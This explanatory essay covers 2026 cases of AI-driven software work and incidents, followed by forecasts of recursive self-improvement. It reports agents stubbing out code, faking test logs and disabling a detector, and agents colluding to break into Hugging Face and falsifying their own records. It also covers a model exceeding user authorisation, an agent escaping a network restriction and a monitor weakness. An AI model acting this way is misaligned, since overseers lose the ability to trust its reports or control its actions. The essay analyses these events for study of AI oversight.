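Bun runs programs written in JavaScript. Jarred Sumner wrote the original in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory by hand. Forgetting to release it, or releasing it twice, caused leaks and crashes that he was tired of fixing one at a time. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how AI agents translated all 535,496 lines from Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026, with him as the only supervising engineer. Up to 64 agents worked at once, using a version of Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic had not yet released. At Anthropic's usual prices, the work would have cost about $165,000. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

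To prepare, he spent three hours discussing with Claude how each common pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the process on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. One agent translated each file, two reviewed it for faults, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers could not see the translator's reasoning and had instructions to assume the code was wrong.

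There were several false starts. Two minutes into the full run, agents began undoing each other's work. Later, when Sumner asked for code that compiled, they substituted empty functions for those that would not compile, much as the early repair programs had removed bugs by deleting features. Each time, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code himself.

The project also depended on Bun's existing tests, which contain more than a million checks. The team had written them in a third language, so it could run them unchanged on the new version. Sumner accepted the rewrite once every test passed, after checking that the tests were actually running. Even so, the tests missed 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. In one, a necessary step was inside a check that Rust leaves out of finished programs, so the code worked for developers but failed for users.

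Translation suits AI unusually well because the old program fully specifies what the new one should do. Sumner says that without AI the team would never have attempted the rewrite and would have kept fixing bugs, so the agents did extra work rather than freeing three engineers for a year.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, but outsiders can check part of his account. Willison found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which runs on Bun. Claude had therefore rewritten part of the software under its own scaffold, a small example of step 4 of the argument. Claude Code's typical start-up time on Linux fell from 517 to 464 milliseconds, which does almost nothing to speed up the next rewrite.

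### Two repairs at Anthropic

Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold in the company's API, the interface through which other programs use its models. An engineer who oversaw the work estimated that a person would have taken four years. That estimate is less certain than the drop in errors, which Anthropic could measure. Anthropic says this was another job that nobody would have done without AI.

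The other repair was urgent because a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little text about the problem. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that triggered the crash. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. The diagnosis took about two hours, while Anthropic says two to three days is normal.

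This case is closer to recursive self-improvement than the other two because the broken software was used to train AI. But the crashes were obvious, and a person had already directed Claude to them. A fault that made a network slightly worse without obvious signs would have been a harder test. Anthropic also chose this example from a class of open-ended problems on which about one in four sessions did not clearly succeed.

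### Perfect scores without solutions

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold, sometimes reported work it had not done. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which helped build the system, describes an agent that wrote a fake log showing that its tests had passed when it had never run them. The log then became part of the agent's working record, and the agent continued as though its changes were sound.

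The researchers tried to get the system to stop inventing results. They wrote a detector for invented results, converted its findings into a score, and asked the system to improve that score. It often found real fixes. But it sometimes disabled the detector against explicit instructions, and one version got a perfect score without solving the problem. The researchers noticed because the system keeps a record of every change.

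Reward hacking does more damage in a self-improving system than in an ordinary program. A junk filter with an inflated score works worse than its score suggests, but the problem is confined to that filter. The Darwin Gödel Machine favours high scorers as parents, so an agent's descendants inherit whatever it did to get its score.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where researchers share AI models and data. The agents were being tested on how well they could attack software. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to see what the models could do, but it had meant each agent to work alone and without the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged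 more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, which no person had ordered. The agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. The agents rarely gave up on a hopeless task, and some took bigger risks the longer they worked.

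Wijk and colleagues studied the reasoning that the agents wrote down during the task and concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal an answer key. Fortune (2026) had reported in late July that the agents were looking through Hugging Face's data for answers that would let them pass, with no intention of doing harm. But most of the agents could already produce the right answers by cheating, and they expected the scorer to check how they had found them. OpenAI's scorer did not make that check, so the attack gained them nothing.

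Some agents noted that the attack was probably unauthorised but took part anyway. One stopped because of this concern, and another then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI also found that elaborate cheating became more common during one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, and that the training procedure then reinforced it. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to cheat in the July test.

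The investigation was limited. Three people spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had falsified some of the record of its own actions on a small scale. The investigators could not say how common such behaviour is. According to The Decoder, METR argues that finding out would require investigators to run the models themselves and search the training data for similar incidents.

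### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI found the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra in its own tests, before any customer used it, and in late September 2026 shelved the release planned for October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done. It had also become less likely to stop before finishing a job, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within bounds. The agents in the July attack were also very persistent and had little regard for limits.

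The UK AI Security Institute ran models through simulated security exercises and counted how often they completed an unauthorised attack on software suppliers. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that this happened in 29.2 per cent of runs with the earlier GPT-6 Astra, 6.3 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol and none with GPT-5.5, which had fewer tests. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, and the models may have behaved differently if they recognised a simulation, so the figures are a poor guide to ordinary use. They are still evidence that the problem can grow as models become more capable.

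### How people could lose control

When a company gives an agent a large goal, the agent chooses the steps, some of which may be harmful. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to get a good score on a test, and needed no hostile final goal. An AI that ran a whole research programme would make far more such choices, and would have more computing power and access to the software that trains its successors.

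Its flaws could then pass to those successors. Anthropic thinks the rare misbehaviour of today's models could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build other models, until people lose control. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of its tasks. If each generation misbehaves 1.5 times as often as the one before, the sixth successor will misbehave in about 11 per cent. If the rate instead halves with each generation, the sixth successor will misbehave in about one task in 6,400. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth.

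People would also see less and less of the work. The Bun rewrite added about a million lines, which would take one person about fifty working weeks to read at 500 lines an hour. Sumner read many of them himself, but for the rest he relied on checking that the AI reviewers were doing their job. The investigators at OpenAI similarly had to trust AI readers, even though they were investigating AI agents.

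The cases support these three parts of the argument to very different degrees. The July attack shows that agents can choose a harmful step and recruit hundreds of other agents to join in. The evidence that flaws pass from one generation to the next is weaker. Training strengthened a bad habit in OpenAI's model, but people had designed that training, and no AI built a successor that inherited its faults. OpenAI also regained control by stopping the runs and isolating the model's weights, but only after an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported the intrusion.

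### Better models and automatic checks

One answer to the argument is that more capable models will also be better at finding and repairing flaws, including their own. Anthropic says they might solve AI safety problems that people have not, or be wise enough to stop. The Darwin Gödel Machine's real fixes are modest evidence for this view. But greater ability helps only if the model uses it to remove flaws rather than hide them, and the Darwin Gödel Machine also produced fake fixes. GPT-6.1 Astra is further evidence against the view, because it was better at finishing its work than at respecting limits.

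A separate AI could do the checking. OpenAI tested an automatic reviewer on some of the transcripts from the July incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI also reports that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the public ChatGPT's scaffold and instructions. In both cases, OpenAI was testing its own safeguards after it knew what had gone wrong.

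Adding reviewers may help less than it seems. If two reviewers each miss one fault in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, only one fault in a hundred gets past both. If they miss the same faults, one in ten does. In the Bun project, the translator and all of the reviewers were Claude.

Somebody must also act on a warning. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the tests. The people who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know that the agents had been communicating. OpenAI responded faster in September, when an agent in training got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later,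 according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Agents can do a lot in that time. Those working on Bun wrote 1,300 lines a minute at their peak, a rate that would produce nearly 200,000 lines in two and a half hours.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers can also stop altogether. OpenAI delayed its most advanced training runs after the July attack, and after the September escape it halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) links the second pause to different incidents, in which agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. The dates fit the escape better, because *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* (Asianet Newsable) reports that the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October,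 so it began on 20 September, the day the agent escaped.

During the pause in training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the internet, and the company says it fixed these before training resumed. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found a weakness that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

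These pauses show that a leading company can stop its most important work and then resume it. They were short, and OpenAI decided for itself when the problem was solved. Nobody has yet tried a pause that lasts a year, or one that continues while a rival overtakes the company. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

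### Calls to slow down, and the objections

Anthropic argued in June 2026 that the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the most advanced AI development, so that safety research and institutions could keep up. It expected to slow down or pause itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In its report on the July attack, OpenAI accepts the need for "pacing capabilities when needed". In September the heads of both companies called for a slower pace. Cotra, who helped investigate the attack, wrote in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and might be the last.

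President Trump rejected the idea, saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that those who wanted it to were trying to stop its progress because it was well ahead of China. Anthropic itself accepts a version of this objection, that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

An agreement among rivals to pause would also be hard to police. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, its inputs have other uses, and a party that cheats might take the lead. The parties would have to agree beforehand on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic points out that countries have built systems to verify arms treaties, but that these took decades. If only one company pauses, the main effect is to change which company leads.

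Anthropic's record gives outsiders another reason for doubt. Fortune (2026) observed that Anthropic's latest safety policy left the company much less constrained by its own rules than before. A promise to slow down if everyone else does commits a company to little while nobody can verify that the others have slowed down.

The difficulty of verification is a strong objection to relying on a worldwide pause but a weak one to pauses like OpenAI's, because a company has its own reasons to repair a model that breaks into other people's computers and needs nobody's agreement to do so. The progress it would lose by pausing could change its decision. If AI doubles the speed of research, an 11-day pause gives up what used to be 22 days of progress, and rivals who keep going gain that much more. Recursive self-improvement would therefore increase what a company loses by pausing just when people had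 the most reason to stop and check the work.

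## What researchers and forecasters expect

How much a company loses by pausing depends on how soon AI speeds up its own development. Expert forecasts for that and related events range from 2027 into the next century, but many of the forecasters are answering different questions. The same person could, without contradiction, expect AI to replace the programmers at AI companies in 2028, build its own successor without human help in 2031, and do every job better than people in 2060.

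### What surveys and panels asked

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that since 2016 has questioned researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the answers 2,778 of them gave in late 2023. Some estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. Others answered a question about occupations instead of tasks, and their combined forecast reached 50 per cent only in 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so a change of wording shifted the answer by 69 years. A year earlier, the two answers had been 2060 and 2164.

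AI Impacts also asked respondents to judge an argument about the feedback loop, which holds that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. Just over half gave the argument about an even chance or better of being broadly correct, much as in 2016. The question covers all technology and assumes this automation, so the answers don't show when respondents expect the turning point.

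In a 2025 pilot study, METR asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) for the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. The experts put it at 20 per cent and the superforecasters at 8 per cent.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its own panel in April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. An AI could take over AI research long before it met this definition, since it might still be worse at law than the best tenth of lawyers. The 2050 figure is therefore weak evidence against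 an early turning point.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asking whether they expected AI to automate AI research and what might follow. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, and 20 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. However, 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path through small improvements, whereas academics more often expected major obstacles.

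Those proportions may not hold for the whole field, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and many came from workshops on related subjects or through personal contacts. Some participants named evidence that would change their minds. One professor wanted to see an AI write 10,000 lines of entirely correct code. The following spring, the agents that rewrote Bun produced more than 500,000 lines, though not all of them were correct.

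### Dates from individuals and companies

Several people have given dates for events closer to the turning point. Jack Clark of Anthropic published his estimate in *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) and called it a "reluctant view". In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, Schlak (2026) interviewed Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who co-founded Recursive Superintelligence to build self-improving AI. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* quotes the target that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has set for the company. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, revised its estimates in November 2026. The blogger thezvi quotes the revision in *Quickly, There’s No Time* and adds his own forecast.

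| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, May 2026 | An AI system that could plausibly build its own successor with no people involved | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI | A "meaningful, fully automated AI researcher" | March 2028 (a target) |
| Clune, July 2026 | A self-improving AI | About 10% within two years, 50% within five |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | An AI that can take over AI research | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
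| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | An AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
| thezvi, November 2026 | An AI that can take over AI research | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

Clark and Clune seem to disagree sharply, but they may be forecasting different events. If Clune's probability rises evenly between his two dates, it reaches about 16 per cent by the end of 2028, roughly a quarter of Clark's. Clark requires only that a system could plausibly do the job, so his forecast could come true at a company that still employed all its researchers. Clune, as quoted, didn't define a self-improving AI.

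OpenAI's date is a goal, so missing it wouldn't show that anyone had misjudged the odds. The company announced on time, in September 2026, that it had met its earlier goal of a research intern, though it had defined that goal itself. *2027*, from the personal blog therandomarchivist, reports that in November OpenAI classified a newer model, Astra 6.2, as "High" in AI self-improvement. That level is equivalent to a good mid-career research engineer, still well short of a researcher that can work without people.

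Zitong Yang, who wrote his Stanford doctorate on self-improving AI and was about to join OpenAI, was unsure whether AI would ever improve itself without people. He told Schlak that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before, and the most alarming forecasts followed. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted that AI might take control from people within six to twelve months. Cotra (2026) calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

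The dispute about self-sustaining acceleration is over whether that condition holds. Infobae reports that METR's investigators saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but that they had changed their minds about possible bottlenecks several times during the work and had no confidence in that conclusion.

### The paper that Clark and Clune both signed

Two months before these forecasts, Clark and Clune co-authored *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its 22 authors also include Pachocki and two pioneers of neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less, a much weaker condition than growth to infinity.

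They think AI is on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, "and possibly all of it". They also think the productivity gains from automation are still too small to set off an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. They list several possible obstacles, including diminishing returns, computing power, hard-to-automate tasks and slow processes such as training runs, but call the evidence on several of them mixed or indirect.

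The paper's only date comes from "some tentative extrapolations", which suggest that by mid-2028 AI will be able to do research projects that take people months. A note explains that this extends the trend in METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the horizon was 16 hours in April 2026, about the longest that METR's tasks could measure, doubling every three months would take it past 8,000 hours, or four working years, by July 2028. Doubling every seven months, as it did over the longer record, would take it to only about 230 hours, or six working weeks. Both figures are for clearly specified tasks that AI would complete only half the time.

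A bolder estimate is that, after full automation, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if the returns to research stayed at their past level and nothing else got in the way. This assumes that efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months and that each later doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before.

The 76 per cent comes from averaging estimates for three fields of AI research, which gives *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01. With *λ* above 1, twice as many researchers make more than twice as much progress, although in Jones's model they should duplicate some of each other's work. Lowering *λ* to 1 while keeping the ratio *λ*/*β* the same lengthens the year and a half to nearly two years, which is still very fast. The larger doubt is whether the ratio is above 1, since the range of plausible values extends well below 1 for two of the three fields.

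News reports emphasised different points. The Korean report *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협* (정, 2026) said the researchers thought most projects lasting months could be automated within two years, but omitted that the extrapolations were tentative. InfoCom's Greek report, *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), stressed that an intelligence explosion remains uncertain and that the researchers from AI companies had signed in a personal capacity. Clark and Clune differ widely on dates, which helps explain the cautious wording. All 22 agreed that governments should prepare now, starting with mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research.

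### What the forecasters stand to gain

Many of the people best placed to forecast self-improving AI profit from the belief that it is near. Clune's company raised more than $650 million within a few months. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes another start-up, Discovery Loop, which has backing from Google and plans to use its automated research system first on its own AI. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR to examine its data, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Cotra notes that Anthropic, in its filing for the sale, warns that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Companies have to disclose risks in such filings, but some investors will read this risk as good news.

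Some independent forecasters also have financial ties to AI companies. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists Jonas Vollmer as a member of the AI Futures team, and his investment firm bought an early stake in Anthropic.

Sceptics have incentives too. An academic told Field and colleagues that anyone who raises the subject at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers replied that they had seen too many confident objections turn out false. But people who already believed in rapid progress were more likely to join those companies.

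These interests don't predict the forecasts very well. Clune has a larger stake in self-improving AI than almost anyone, but his odds for the next two years are the lowest in the table, though a five-year horizon may suit his investors. Clark accompanies his estimate with a call for the option to slow down, which would cost his company money.

### How earlier forecasts fared

In 1965 I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. Such forecasts have long been wrong, which is a good reason to distrust confident dates. Recent errors, however, have often come from expecting AI to progress more slowly than it did.

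Kokotajlo has the best-known forecasting record. In 2021 he published a year-by-year account of what AI would be like up to 2026. A colleague who helped write his next scenario, *AI 2027*, considers the account remarkably accurate in a review on Astral Codex Ten. However, Kokotajlo expected American restrictions on chip exports in 2024 (they came in 2022) and a rise in AI-written propaganda that had not appeared by early 2025. In *AI 2027*, coding agents set off an intelligence explosion in 2027, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028.

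In December 2025 the team published a new model that seemed to abandon those dates. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) reports its headline forecasts as May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give it up. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, relaying The Guardian, described the change as postponing the end of the world.

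Part of the apparent change came from comparing the team's most likely year, which the scenario had used, with the new figures, which were medians. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5 per cent chance of happening in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 in 2028 and 10 in 2029, and spreads the other 50 thinly over later years. That single forecast has a most likely year of 2027 and a median at the end of 2029. According to Longterm Wiki, the team complained that newspapers had confused the two measures. Kokotajlo did agree that his estimates had become a little later.

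Forecasts soon became earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, his colleague Eli Lifland moved his median for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. If one report can move a careful forecaster's date by three years, there can't have been much evidence for the earlier date, and the new one could move just as far.

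Others also expected slower progress. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, predicted that AI would speed up AI progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team expected no substantial acceleration, according to thezvi. METR's estimate for Anthropic turned out much higher, and Kokotajlo had given such a fast acceleration only about a 4 per cent chance. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks recent benchmark results show that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

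Many of the forecasts will be hard to score. Someone would have to decide what Clune meant by a self-improving AI, and whether a system "could plausibly" build its successor if no company lets it try. An AI company may never reveal whether it would rather lose its engineers or its AI. The threefold acceleration forecast in METR's pilot has a number and a date, but checking it by 2029 will require AI companies to keep letting outsiders measure their progress.
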